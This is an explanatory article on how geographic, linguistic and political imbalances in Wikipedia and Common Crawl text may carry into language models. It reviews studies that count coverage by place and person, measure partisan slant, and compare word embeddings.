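# How bias in Wikipedia and Western-centred web text can shape language models

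## Wikipedia, web crawls and how models learn from them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Most of what the models can state about people, countries and history comes from text that people wrote for other purposes. Most of that text is from public web pages, with a small but valued share from Wikipedia, the volunteer-written encyclopedia. It covers rich Western countries more fully than the rest of the world, and critics say parts of it are politically slanted. The models' answers may have the same biases.

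### From web page to assistant

A language model learns from a collection of text called its training corpus. Modern corpora contain trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Outsiders know little about most of these corpora. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose a corpus's size, cutoff date and main sources, and little else. Meta and some others let anyone download the finished model but do not release the training data. A few projects publish everything, and much of the detailed knowledge about training text comes from them. Applying that knowledge to commercial models assumes that their corpora are broadly similar.

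Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded by Gil Elbaz in 2007 that gives away copies of web pages. Its crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, gathers around two billion pages a month (the October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion). Common Crawl can't save the whole web, so it chooses what to fetch first partly by harmonic centrality, a measure that gives a site 1 point for every site that links to it directly, 1/2 for every site two links away, 1/3 for every site three links away, and so on. Well-connected sites therefore tend to be fetched long before a good local website that nobody links to. Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive also holds too much English relative to other languages, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to send in web addresses. The archive matters because so many developers use it. A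 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in filtering web text for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed spam, pornography, pages that were too short or too long, and every page that a language detector did not label as English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. After scoring these for quality and sorting them by topic, the developers used 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents. These web pages supplied 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the main training mix, while academic PDFs supplied 13.6%, program code 6.9%, and Wikipedia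 and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. Raw share is a poor guide to Wikipedia's influence, though, since some developers also use it as the standard of good text when they choose which web pages to keep. The corpus is almost entirely in English because its developers chose to filter out other languages, whatever the crawl contained.

Training then proceeds in stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. The program takes a passage from the corpus, hides what follows, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In Barolo's illustration, a model that has processed the words "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men". If the hidden word is "participants", the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, −ln(0.08), or about 2.5. If the model had given it 50%, the error would have been about 0.7.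 The training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error, and then moves on to the next token. Nobody marks any sentence as true, fair or important. A claim that a thousand documents make in different words affects the parameters about a thousand times as often as a claim that appears in one.

What comes out of pretraining is a base model, which continues text. Ask it a question and it may well reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. (Some developers add short intermediate stages before going further. Olmo 3 had one of 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.)

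Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two steps. Developers first train it on example instructions paired with good answers; InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used only about 13,000 of these. Then people rank several answers to the same question, a separate program is trained to predict their preferences, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Both steps change the same parameters that pretraining set, so an assistant's answers are influenced by both the text of the web and the taste of the people who wrote the examples and ranked the answers.

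### Why developers want Wikipedia

Wikipedia is tiny compared with the web, but developers make a point of including it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, give the usual reasons: its scale, its ease of use, its permissive licence, and its aim of covering all human knowledge. The licence matters because it lets anyone copy, alter and even sell the text, provided that they credit the source and share the result on the same terms, whereas most web pages come with no such permission. The prose is also clean, with full sentences and a predictable layout. The AI Alliance, a consortium that promotes open AI development, adds that volunteers review the articles and that each article has citations and a full edit history, so developers can check where a statement came from.

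By January 2026 Wikipedia had more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). Wikimedia Enterprise is the commercial service through which the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, supplies data to large users. Its partners include Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Many smaller languages have little edited text online outside Wikipedia.

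The foundation goes further, claiming that when developers leave Wikipedia out, their models' answers become "significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable", The Decoder reports. The foundation had an interest in saying so, because it was asking AI companies for credit and payment at the time. Developers' actions are better evidence of how much they value Wikipedia. Nearly all of them use it in pretraining, according to *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), and they also use it to build post-training examples and test questions. But test questions drawn from Wikipedia can't show whether a model lacks knowledge that Wikipedia also leaves out.

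### How volunteers write it

Around 250,000 volunteers edit Wikipedia, according to TechSpot. Gururangan and colleagues point out that although anyone can edit, a fairly small number of people write most of the text. Wikipedia's three core content policies are neutral point of view, verifiability, and no original research (Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein, 2018, *Mind Your POV*).

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires "representing fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias" the significant views that reliable sources have published. Editors may not vote to suspend it. An editor who thinks an article violates the policy can put a warning at the top, and others then debate the issue on the article's discussion page. Pavalanathan and colleagues followed nearly 7,500 disputed articles and found that loaded words became rarer after a warning was added,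 but the editors whose sentences had needed correcting mostly kept writing as before. The policy's wording has also changed since January 2002, when Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger drafted a version saying that an article should not even imply that one side of a dispute is right. People have long disagreed about whether Wikipedia lives up to either his version or the current one.

Each language has its own edition of Wikipedia, with its own editors and choice of subjects. The editions are separate encyclopedias rather than translations of one master copy, so the French and Arabic articles on the Algerian War may not share a sentence. A developer can leave most editions out of a model's training data. Olmo 3's corpus contains two, the English edition and the "Simple English" one, which uses easier words. Both were copied in March 2023, so they don't include later corrections.

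Wikipedia's verifiability policy ties it to the published record more than any other policy does. The policy reads, "Even if you're sure something is true, it must be verifiable", which means that a reader could check it in a reliable published source. Wikipedia also bans original research, so an editor cannot get around this requirement by interviewing people and writing up the results.

Suppose there are two towns of 40,000 people, one in Ohio and one in Chad. The Ohio town has had a newspaper since the 1880s, and a university press has published a book about its steelworks. People in the Chadian town know just as much about their own past, but they pass it on in conversation and in radio programmes that nobody archived. An editor who treats both towns fairly and follows every rule writes an article on each. The Ohio article has 3,000 words and sixty citations. The Chadian article has perhaps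 150 words, covering the town's location, its population, and a flood that a foreign news agency happened to report. A corpus that includes both articles gets twenty times as much text about the Ohio town from them, and much of the text about the Chadian town concerns a disaster.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy does not correct for this. It requires articles to cover views published in reliable sources proportionately, so it does not help to include views that no reliable source has published.

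### Coverage, slant and the word "Western"

The two towns illustrate coverage imbalance, where people have written much more about some places, languages or groups than about others. As a real example, Gururangan and colleagues report that seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are presidents of the United States. Two of the others are major figures in Christianity, and the tenth is Queen Victoria. Coverage can be imbalanced even if every sentence is fair, and articles can mention a president constantly while mostly criticising him.

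Editorial slant is a systematic lean in tone, framing, choice of sources or omissions. Pavalanathan and colleagues give a small example. A Wikipedia article described something called the BL Republic as "dictated" by its two leaders, until an editor changed the word to "overseen". Both versions are the same length and put the same people in charge, but the earlier one gives readers a lower opinion of them. Because slant is systematic, a researcher has to show that such choices tend to go the same way across many articles, not just one.

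Omissions are harder to classify, since a missing fact can be either a gap in coverage or a sign of slant. A reasonable test is whether a usable source existed. If no newspaper ever reported a massacre, its absence from Wikipedia is a coverage gap inherited from the published record. If several reliable newspapers reported it, and editors exclude such reports when one side is to blame but not when the other is, the omission is slant. It matters which of the two a study has found, because the remedies differ. Adding articles about Chad or lengthening the one on the Chadian town would reduce a coverage gap, but would not remove loaded verbs.

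In studies of this subject, "Western" usually refers to Western Europe and North America. Gururangan and colleagues write of American and Western European perspectives in the corpora as a whole, but of a narrower Anglo-American perspective in English Wikipedia. Other researchers add Australia and New Zealand, compare rich countries with poor ones, or compare English with every other language. These groupings only partly overlap, so a finding about one may not apply to another. Japan is rich but not Western by most definitions, Portugal is Western but not English-speaking, and Nigeria has many English speakers but is neither rich nor Western.

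### Three claims and the evidence for each

It is easy to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. The text is skewed: the corpus, or a source such as Wikipedia that feeds into it, has a coverage imbalance or an editorial slant.
2. The model is skewed: its answers favour some places, groups or opinions in a way that the facts do not justify.
3. The skew in the text causes the skew in the model.

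A model that ranks Norway above Chad in income per head is correct, but the income figures don't support ranking Norwegians above Chadians in intelligence. That second ranking is a trait judgement, meaning a judgement about what a group of people is like.

Evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third. Suppose a model rates hospitals more highly in countries with more web pages. The pages may have caused the ratings, but rich countries have both more web pages and better-equipped hospitals, so an accurate model would show the same pattern. The people who ranked answers in post-training may also have influenced the ratings through their own views about which countries are well run. Conversely, an assistant may seem even-handed despite a badly skewed corpus, because it learned in post-training to decline questions that would reveal the skew.

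Researchers have four main ways to test these claims. One is to measure the text itself, by counting articles, words and citations or by scoring tone. This can show that a corpus is skewed, but not what a model learns from it.

Training experiments are the most direct way to test whether training text causes bias in a model's answers. Researchers train copies of the same model on different text, or give a finished model continued pretraining (further next-word training on documents they have chosen), and then compare the answers. If only the text differs, they can attribute differences in the answers to it. It remains uncertain whether the same thing happens in a much larger model, where those documents are a far smaller share of the training text.

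Researchers trace a model's answer by searching its training corpus for passages that match the answer or could have given rise to it. A match shows that the model had the material to learn from, but not that this material produced the answer. Tracing requires a corpus that is open to inspection, and Ettinger and colleagues give tracing as a main reason for publishing everything that went into Olmo 3.

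Of the four methods, only audits work on any chatbot, including those whose makers disclose nothing. The researcher puts many controlled questions to the finished model, perhaps changing only the name of a country, and looks for a pattern in the replies. An audit can show that a model is skewed, but it cannot by itself show whether pretraining or post-training is responsible. If the chatbot was using live search, the pattern may also come from web pages it fetched while answering.

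## Measuring who and what Wikipedia and the web cover

### Counting places

Many Wikipedia articles about places and events carry a geotag, which gives the subject's coordinates. Mark Graham, a geographer at the Oxford Internet Institute, used these tags to measure how evenly Wikipedia covers the world. His first maps, in *mapping the geographies of wikipedia content*, used data from August 2009, when almost half a million articles were geotagged. A fuller study by Graham, Hogan and colleagues (2014), *Uneven Geographies of User-Generated Information*, covered 44 language editions.

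The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* (2014) used copies of the editions made in November 2012. It left out articles with more than four geotags, which are mostly lists, and gave each remaining article a single location, using its most frequent geotag or the first one if none repeated. Western and Central Europe had about half of all the articles. Africa had about 2.6%, despite having 14% of the world's people and 20% of its land. Antarctica, with 14,959 articles, had more than any African country. Coverage was also uneven outside the West, with just over 94,000 articles for Japan and only 88,342 for the whole of the Middle East and North Africa.

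A language model learns from words, so article counts are only a rough guide to what it processes. Articles about the densely covered part of Europe averaged 419 words, and those about the rest of the world averaged 455. The half of the articles about this part of Europe therefore contained about 48% of the text, nearly the same share.

Dividing by population makes the gap easier to see. Arabic Wikipedia had 433 geotagged articles about Egypt and 2,428 about Italy, the New Statesman (2014) reported from the same research. Egypt then had about 85 million people and Italy about 60 million. That gives 433 ÷ 85, or about 5 articles per million Egyptians, and 2,428 ÷ 60, or about 40 articles per million Italians. In an encyclopedia written in Egypt's own language, Italy had eight times as many articles per inhabitant. (Researchers who later compared six collections of Arabic text found Arabic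 Wikipedia the most Western-centred of them.)

These counts are old, and newer ones are less rigorous. The Oxford Internet Institute published new maps in 2018, when Africa had almost twice Europe's population but only 15% as many articles, or roughly a twelfth as many per person. In August 2025 Anusha Alikhan, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief communications officer, gave the news site SciDev.Net a much higher figure, saying that Africa accounts for around 10% of Wikipedia articles (*African science and tech ‘missing’ from Wikipedia*, 2025). According to an undated and evidently older Wikimedia Foundation document, only 2.5% of English Wikipedia's content relates to Africa.

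Coverage of Africa has probably grown, but it's hard to believe it quadrupled. One figure is for the English edition and the other is apparently for all editions, and the SciDev.Net article does not explain how the 10% was calculated. The same article gives Wikipedia 15 billion readers, almost twice the number of people alive, so its figures may be unreliable. Even if 10% is right, it is well below Africa's share of the world's population, which is now nearly a fifth.

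Geotags also miss articles that are not about a place. For *Are Wikipedia articles representative of Western or world knowledge?* (2024), published in the Wikipedia volunteers' newspaper, the editor PAC2 looked up the birthplace of every person linked from general articles such as "Music". In the English article on music, 65 of 73 people (89%) came from Europe or North America. The Spanish article linked to nobody from South America, although most Spanish speakers live in Latin America. In the Arabic article, 79% of the people came from outside Europe and North America, even though the Arabic edition covered Egypt's towns poorly.

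PAC2 examined only three topics in five languages, and concedes that nobody knows what the fair percentage would be. Still, the measure reflects how general articles cover a region, which article counts can't show because adding separate articles about the region can raise its count without changing the general ones. An editor who commented on the piece had tried to add a short section on Latin America to the article on the history of video games, and found that such additions tend to be controversial. Writing a separate article on video games in Nigeria was easier, but only people already interested in Nigeria read it.

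### Counting people

The newest large count of people comes from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, which stores facts as machine-readable statements such as "Wangari Maathai: citizenship: Kenya". Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, downloaded the records of 6.5 million people on 6 August 2026. Many of these people have no article in a given edition of Wikipedia, so the results are only a guide to Wikipedia's coverage.

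Western Europe and North America, with 14% of the world's population, accounted for about 53% of the citizenship statements. The United States came first with 9.5%. Norway, with between five and six million people, came sixth with 3.4%, just behind Indonesia. But only 38% of the records listed a citizenship, and the rest may not follow the same pattern.

The database also depends on which facts volunteers and institutions have entered. Czech speakers make up about 0.15% of the world's population, yet Czech accounts for more than 7% of the statements about which languages people speak or write. This is probably because someone entered this fact very diligently for Czech people, rather than because Czech speakers are fifty times as likely as others to be famous. Some of the apparent excess of Germans or Norwegians could have a similar cause.

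Women made up 28.7% of the 5.2 million people whose sex or gender Wikidata records. Kronk mentions an earlier figure of 22%, from 2021. The share varies by occupation, from 11% of physicists to 98% of beauty pageant contestants. Some of the gender gap exists because armies and churches historically kept women out of the posts that make people notable. The total therefore doesn't measure how often editors pass over a woman when they would have written about a man with the same achievements and number of published sources.

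### Who does the writing

People in rich countries write most of Wikipedia, including much of its content about poor ones. In 2014, all of Africa made slightly fewer edits than the Netherlands and 7% as many as the United States, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. More recently, Alikhan reported that 2% of editors are African.

Graham also measured how much of the editing about each country comes from people with strong associations with it. *Map Of The Day* (Pollock, 2013) quotes the results as 85% for the United States, 78% for the United Kingdom, 68% for the Philippines and 65% for India. Nigeria's share was much lower, even though English is its official language too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Explaining locally-contributed content in Wikipedia about Sub-Saharan Africa* describes how locals elsewhere in the poorer world wrote only a small minority of the content about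 their own region. Outsiders can write a good article about Lagos, but they are less likely to know which of its markets or musicians deserve articles.

Most editors are also men. Around 13% of active editors on Wikimedia projects have identified as women. A small study, *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026), examined 80 English articles, half of them on controversial subjects, using material from January 2021 to March 2025. It recorded available information about each article's most active editors, which gave 800 article-editor observations. The editor publicly identified as female in 14.2% of these observations, and was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan in 67.9%.

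The two-thirds figure is a share of editor-article pairs, not of Wikipedia's editors, so someone who is very active on five of the articles counts five times. The location data depend on whatever geographic information was available, and editors who reveal where they live may differ from those who don't. The eighty articles were chosen so that half would be contentious, so they are not a random sample of Wikipedia's millions. The country grouping also includes Japan, which makes it closer to "rich countries" than to "the West". The result fits the older counts of edits, but would be weak evidence without them.

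### Small editions

Wikipedia relies on readers to notice mistakes, and many languages have hardly anyone to do so. Wikipedia has more than 300 editions, but Wikimedia researchers counted only a little over 160 actively edited languages in *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020).

The best-known failure is the Wikipedia edition in Scots, a close relative of English spoken in Scotland. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that one administrator, an American teenager who did not speak Scots, had written tens of thousands of its articles. He had started at the age of twelve, apparently with good intentions. Many of his articles were English sentences with individual words replaced from a dictionary or respelled to look Scottish. As a result, part of the largest collection of Scots on the internet was for years not real Scots.

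The problem in the Greenlandic Wikipedia was machine translation. Fewer than 60,000 people live in Greenland, and very few of them edited the Greenlandic edition. Outsiders filled it instead, often by pasting in machine translations. A single Greenlandic word can express a whole English sentence, and translation programs trained on little Greenlandic text handle such words badly. The volunteer who ran the edition, himself a learner of the language, concluded that most of it was beyond repair and asked Wikimedia to close it. Wikimedia agreed in 2025.

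Such errors can compound. Developers train translation programs on Wikipedia because there is little other text in the language. The programs translate badly, well-meaning people paste the results into Wikipedia, and developers train the next generation of programs on them.

Ten thousand bad articles do far more harm in a small language than in a large one. Suppose a language has 50,000 pages in Common Crawl and a Wikipedia edition of 20,000 articles, half of them bad machine translations. A developer who combines the two gets 70,000 documents, one in seven of which is a bad translation. In English, a single monthly crawl has almost 900 million pages, so 10,000 bad articles would amount to about one for every 90,000 pages.

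Real languages come close to this example. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, makes up about 0.009% of Common Crawl, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of how well models handle many languages. In an archive the size of October 2026's, that would be fewer than 200,000 pages for a country of more than 17 million people. Tagalog has about the same share, partly because people in the Philippines write so much online in English. Widely spoken languages can also have tiny Wikipedias. The old Wikimedia Foundation document lists Hausa with 44 million speakers but only 1,400 articles. The Hausa edition has since grown and is now among the largest of the 18 African-language editions.

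### What Common Crawl collects

Common Crawl supplies far more training text than Wikipedia, and its coverage depends heavily on how its crawler chooses pages. In 2023, Mozilla Foundation researcher Stefan Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main engineer. He published the results in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) and in a peer-reviewed version, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). The engineer said the popular idea that Common Crawl is a copy of the entire web is "absolutely not true".

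Common Crawl's crawler works from a database of known addresses, which held 25 billion in August 2023, and can visit only a fraction of them each month. It sets priorities using harmonic centrality, a score based on links, which affects both whether it visits a site and how many pages it takes. Addresses that are new, or that it has not visited recently, get a higher priority. Even so, about half of the addresses in a typical month have appeared in earlier crawls, partly because sites such as Wikipedia always score highly. The crawler takes only some of Wikipedia's articles, so developers who want them all have to get them separately.

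Common Crawl could collect more, but its director expects a crawl ten times as large to be of lower quality, because it would reach further down the ranking and include more junk. Good local sites with few links also rank low.

Some of the bias towards English arises because Common Crawl's computers are in the United States. Baack explains that sites available in several languages tend to serve them the English version. Other gaps arise because some website owners, including the New York Times and Facebook, block the crawler from most or all of their pages.

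Even in Europe, the archive misses many registered domains. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) compared the domains in crawls from July to September 2026 with national registers. The crawls reached 13.4% of the registered domains ending in .de, Germany's suffix, and between 18% and 24% of those in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Some registered domains have no working website, so the share of working sites reached is higher than these percentages.

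The table below compares languages. The Common Crawl and speaker shares come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The last column is an April 2026 estimate for the whole web from *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* by OBDILCI, a research group that studies linguistic diversity on the internet.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) | Share of world's speakers (%) | Estimated share of all web pages (%) |
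|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

English has by far the most pages, but German and Japanese are more over-represented relative to their numbers of speakers. English's share of pages is 2.3 times its share of speakers, while the ratio is more than 3.5 for both German and Japanese and about one sixth for Arabic. Czech has around 10 million speakers and Arabic has several hundred million, yet Czech has a larger share of Common Crawl (1.15%) than Arabic.

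*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) gives a slightly lower English share, 40.6%, for the July 2026 crawl, with Persian at 0.70% and Arabic at 0.65%. The gap between languages can be far wider in Common Crawl's separate archive of news articles. *Infini-News* (2026) plots the monthly number of articles in five large languages and five small ones. The small languages had between ten thousand and a million times fewer articles, and in some months they had none. But model developers use the news archive much less than the main one.

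A text's language is a poor guide to the place it comes from or describes. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of datasets for building and testing language software, does not assign a dataset to a country merely because it is in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Swahili, since people in many countries use these languages. A page in English may come from Lagos or Mumbai, and may describe life there better than a page in any other language.

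Common Crawl publishes a cruder geographical measure, which sorts pages by the ending of their web address. In its crawls up to early 2026, 29.7% of pages had a European ending such as .de or .fr, 8.9% an Asian one and 0.6% an African one. Africa's share has risen from 0.03% in 2009. North America appears to have only 1.6%, because American sites mostly use .com. The .com and .net endings don't show where a site is based, and they account for 45% of all pages. These pages must include many from African businesses and newspapers, so 0.6% is too low an estimate of Africa's share.

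### Does the imbalance only reflect sources and internet users?

A defender of Wikipedia could accept all these numbers but deny that they show any fault in it, arguing that Wikipedia and Common Crawl simply reflect inequalities in publishing and internet access. Wikipedia summarises published sources and is written by volunteers online, so it will have more on countries that people have published more about and on countries where more people are online.

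Graham and colleagues tested part of this argument with a statistical model that predicts how many geotagged articles a country will have from its population, broadband access, and the number of Wikipedia edits made there. The Oxford Internet Institute's *What explains the worldwide patterns in user-generated geographical content?* (2014) reports that these three factors explained much of the variation between countries. They also explain much of the shortage of articles about sub-Saharan Africa. But most of the Middle East and North Africa had fewer articles than the model predicted. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates fell far short, though both are rich and well connected to the internet.

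Even the part that the model explains does not fully support the defence, because the number of edits from a country depends partly on how Wikipedia works. If Kenyans give up editing because other editors keep deleting their articles for lack of published sources, the low number of Kenyan edits will still count in the model as an explanation for the low number of articles about Kenya. Graham himself suspects that the rules have this effect. He also suspects that places with many articles attract more work, because improving an existing article is easier than starting one. Europe gained an early lead in 2005 and 2006, when editing about it grew much faster than editing about other regions.

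None of the three factors directly measures how much has been published about a country, so the model does not test whether a lack of sources explains thin coverage. A lack of sources could plausibly explain a short article on a remote town in Chad. It is a much less plausible explanation for Egypt, which has had newspapers since the nineteenth century and whose language Arabic Wikipedia's editors can read. Those editors wrote five articles per million Egyptians and forty per million Italians.

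For Common Crawl, the defence depends on how much of the web is in English, which nobody knows. If OBDILCI's estimate of 20% is right, English's share of the archive is about twice its share of the web. But that estimate comes from a model, and other methods give very different figures. W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, found English on 49.6% of sites with a known language in July 2026, as Mortazavi and colleagues note. The two figures may differ partly because some sites use more than one language. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, so counting one language per site would miss much of what they publish.

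Some multilingual sites serve their English versions to American computers, which is a clearer reason to think that the archive adds a bias of its own. A Moroccan hotel may have pages in Arabic, French and English, and the crawler may save only the English ones. Common Crawl has appealed for web addresses in other languages, and reports that it received just over 4,700 from 67 people in the first months. Each address can lead the crawler to others, but this is a very small addition to a database of billions.

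A model trained on the archive gets the same text whatever caused the imbalance. Developers can also make the imbalance much larger, as the Olmo 3 team did by keeping only the English pages.

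## Measuring editorial slant in Wikipedia

Measuring slant, unlike counting articles, requires an opinion about what a fair article looks like. If Wikipedia's article on a senator is mostly critical, it may be slanted, or it may accurately describe a senator who took bribes. Researchers have no perfectly neutral article to compare it with, so they use substitutes. They compare Wikipedia's wording with the speech of American politicians, or its tone about the left with its tone about the right. They also check which newspapers it cites and compare its articles with those in other encyclopedias. Critics can dispute each of these standards, and how slanted Wikipedia appears depends on which one a researcher picks.

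### Counting partisan phrases

Politicians from the two main American parties often use different names for the same thing. Republicans tend to call a tax on inheritances the "death tax", while Democrats call it the "estate tax". Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, searched encyclopedia articles for 1,000 phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's.

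Each article gets a slant score based on the political phrases in it. The score is negative if the phrases are mostly Democratic, positive if they are mostly Republican, and zero if the two balance out or neither appears. Scores in the study ranged from −0.61 to 0.62. Greenstein and Zhu also calculate bias, which they define as the slant score without its sign. Two articles with slants of −0.2 and 0.2 have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.2.

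The study matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with articles on the same subjects in Encyclopaedia Britannica, which relies on experts. Both sets date from June 2012.

| Average per article | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Partisan phrases | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Slant per 1,000 words | −0.03 | −0.06 |
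| Bias per 1,000 words | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Both encyclopedias leaned Democratic, Wikipedia slightly more so. Among subjects with at least 100 pairs of articles, the gap was widest for government (−0.14 against −0.05). Articles about American politicians averaged −0.05 in both.

Much of the difference in slant between Wikipedia and Britannica comes from article length. At least one partisan phrase appears in 73% of the Wikipedia articles but only 34% of Britannica's, which are less than half as long. An article with none of the phrases scores zero, or neutral, even if it is unfair. When Greenstein and Zhu allowed for length, the gap in slant shrank from 0.036 to 0.013. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral than Britannica. The per-word figure is arguably more relevant to language models because they learn from words.

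An article counts as neutral under this measure if its Democratic and Republican phrases cancel out. But "estate tax" is the name used in American law, so an encyclopedia that uses the correct name scores as Democratic. There is also no particular reason to treat the midpoint between two American parties as accurate, especially for readers in other countries. And some of the phrases have no alternative; an editor can hardly write about the Iraq war without "Saddam Hussein". To address this, Greenstein and Zhu had a copy editor check the 1,000 phrases for substitutes. The results were similar when they used only the 638 phrases that had one.

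Comparing Wikipedia with Britannica avoids some of these difficulties, because a subject that tends to be described in Democratic vocabulary will be described that way in both encyclopedias. But the comparison defines "neutral" as matching Britannica, which also leaned Democratic.

Greenstein and Zhu also found that Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a decrease in bias of about 0.01, while doubling an article's length was associated with an increase of about 0.02. On those figures, an article that doubles in length needs about four times as many revisions to stay equally biased. The average article was still not neutral after 1,924 revisions by 839 people. Only the most heavily revised articles were about as unbiased as their Britannica counterparts.

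The study compared different articles on a single date and did not follow any article as it changed, so it does not establish that revision removes bias. According to a summary in Wikipedia's own article *Ideological bias on Wikipedia*, Greenstein and Zhu concluded in an earlier study, from 2012, that revision did little to change individual articles and that Wikipedia's average slant had moved towards the centre mainly because people added new articles with opposing views.

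Experienced editors also think attention matters. Gustafson (2026), in *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, draws on 25 years of editing. She considers many of the most popular political articles very informative, but finds that less prominent ones do not consistently get careful attention. She routinely repairs articles that flatter their subjects or play down negative information, a kind of slant that counting party phrases would miss.

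### Scoring the tone around names

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, measured tone instead of vocabulary. Rozado collected 1,628 political terms, mostly names of people, including recent American presidents, members of Congress, state governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists, British MPs and the prime ministers of Western countries. The rest include news organisations and think tanks. He took most of the terms from existing lists to avoid picking names that suited a conclusion.

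Rozado then found 3.8 million paragraphs containing these terms in an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia and drew a random sample of up to 200 for each term. An OpenAI language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, labelled each paragraph's treatment of the term as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). A term's score is the average of its labels, so a senator with 30 positive, 150 neutral and 20 negative paragraphs would score (30 − 20) ÷ 200, or 0.05. As a check, he ran the same procedure on 24 terms with obvious connotations, such as "compassion" and "Joseph Goebbels", and the scores were as expected.

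Rozado found lower sentiment scores for right-leaning names than for left-leaning ones among presidents, senators, representatives, governors, justices, journalists, news organisations and Western prime ministers. He found no meaningful difference for British MPs or American think tanks. When the model labelled emotions, right-leaning terms appeared more often with anger and disgust, and left-leaning terms with joy.

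Rozado calls the overall tendency "mild to moderate". He measures its size with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread within the groups. He describes the effect as substantial in most categories but negligible for British MPs. Most encyclopedia paragraphs are neutral in tone, so the spread is narrow and a small gap can produce a large d, even if the typical article is not hostile.

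The British result is hard to explain if Wikipedia's editors simply dislike conservatives, since they had several hundred Conservative MPs to write about. Rozado suggests that British politics is less polarised, and that some MPs share their names with other people. Wikipedia's text about obscure MPs may also be mostly neutral in tone.

This study treats Wikipedia as neutral if its tone is equally positive towards left-wing and right-wing figures. That assumes both groups have, on average, equally creditable records and that published sources have described them equally warmly. If one party's politicians had more criminal convictions in some period, an accurate encyclopedia would fail the test. The presidents' category contains only eight people, so one unusual presidency could change its average. Congress has hundreds of members, so one unusual member can't explain its result, but a gap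 in tone could still come from the politicians' conduct, the press coverage of it, or the editors who summarised that coverage. The scores do not separate these causes.

Rozado considers one version of this objection, that conservatives may make angrier statements, which Wikipedia then reports. He replies that the evidence for conservatives being more negative is disputed, and that he told the model to judge how a paragraph treated the person, not what the person had said. His reply answers the objection about angry statements but does not address misconduct or hostile press coverage.

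Using GPT-3.5 Turbo to label the sentences creates another problem. Rozado argues later in the same report that OpenAI's models may have absorbed political associations from Wikipedia. If they have, GPT-3.5 Turbo may label a neutral sentence about a Republican as negative because of those associations. Replacing the names with "Person A" before labelling would be a simple way to test for this.

### Why matching word embeddings do not show a cause

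Rozado also used word embeddings to examine whether Wikipedia's associations appear in AI systems. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from the words that appear nearby, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists.

He trained one set of embeddings on the whole of English Wikipedia, giving each word or name a list of 300 numbers. He took 878 positive and 878 negative words from a standard list and calculated how close each was to the left-leaning and right-leaning names. He measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In most categories, positive words were closer to the left-leaning names and negative words to the right-leaning ones.

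He then repeated the calculation with text-embedding-3-large, a model that OpenAI sells for turning text into such lists. The associations in the two sets were mildly to moderately correlated, so names close to positive words in the Wikipedia embeddings tended to be close to them in OpenAI's as well.

Rozado thinks the most likely explanation is that Wikipedia influenced OpenAI's models. OpenAI has said that it trained earlier models on Wikipedia, and a model released in 2024 cannot have influenced text written by 2022. But he says he cannot rule out a hidden variable that affects both Wikipedia and the models.

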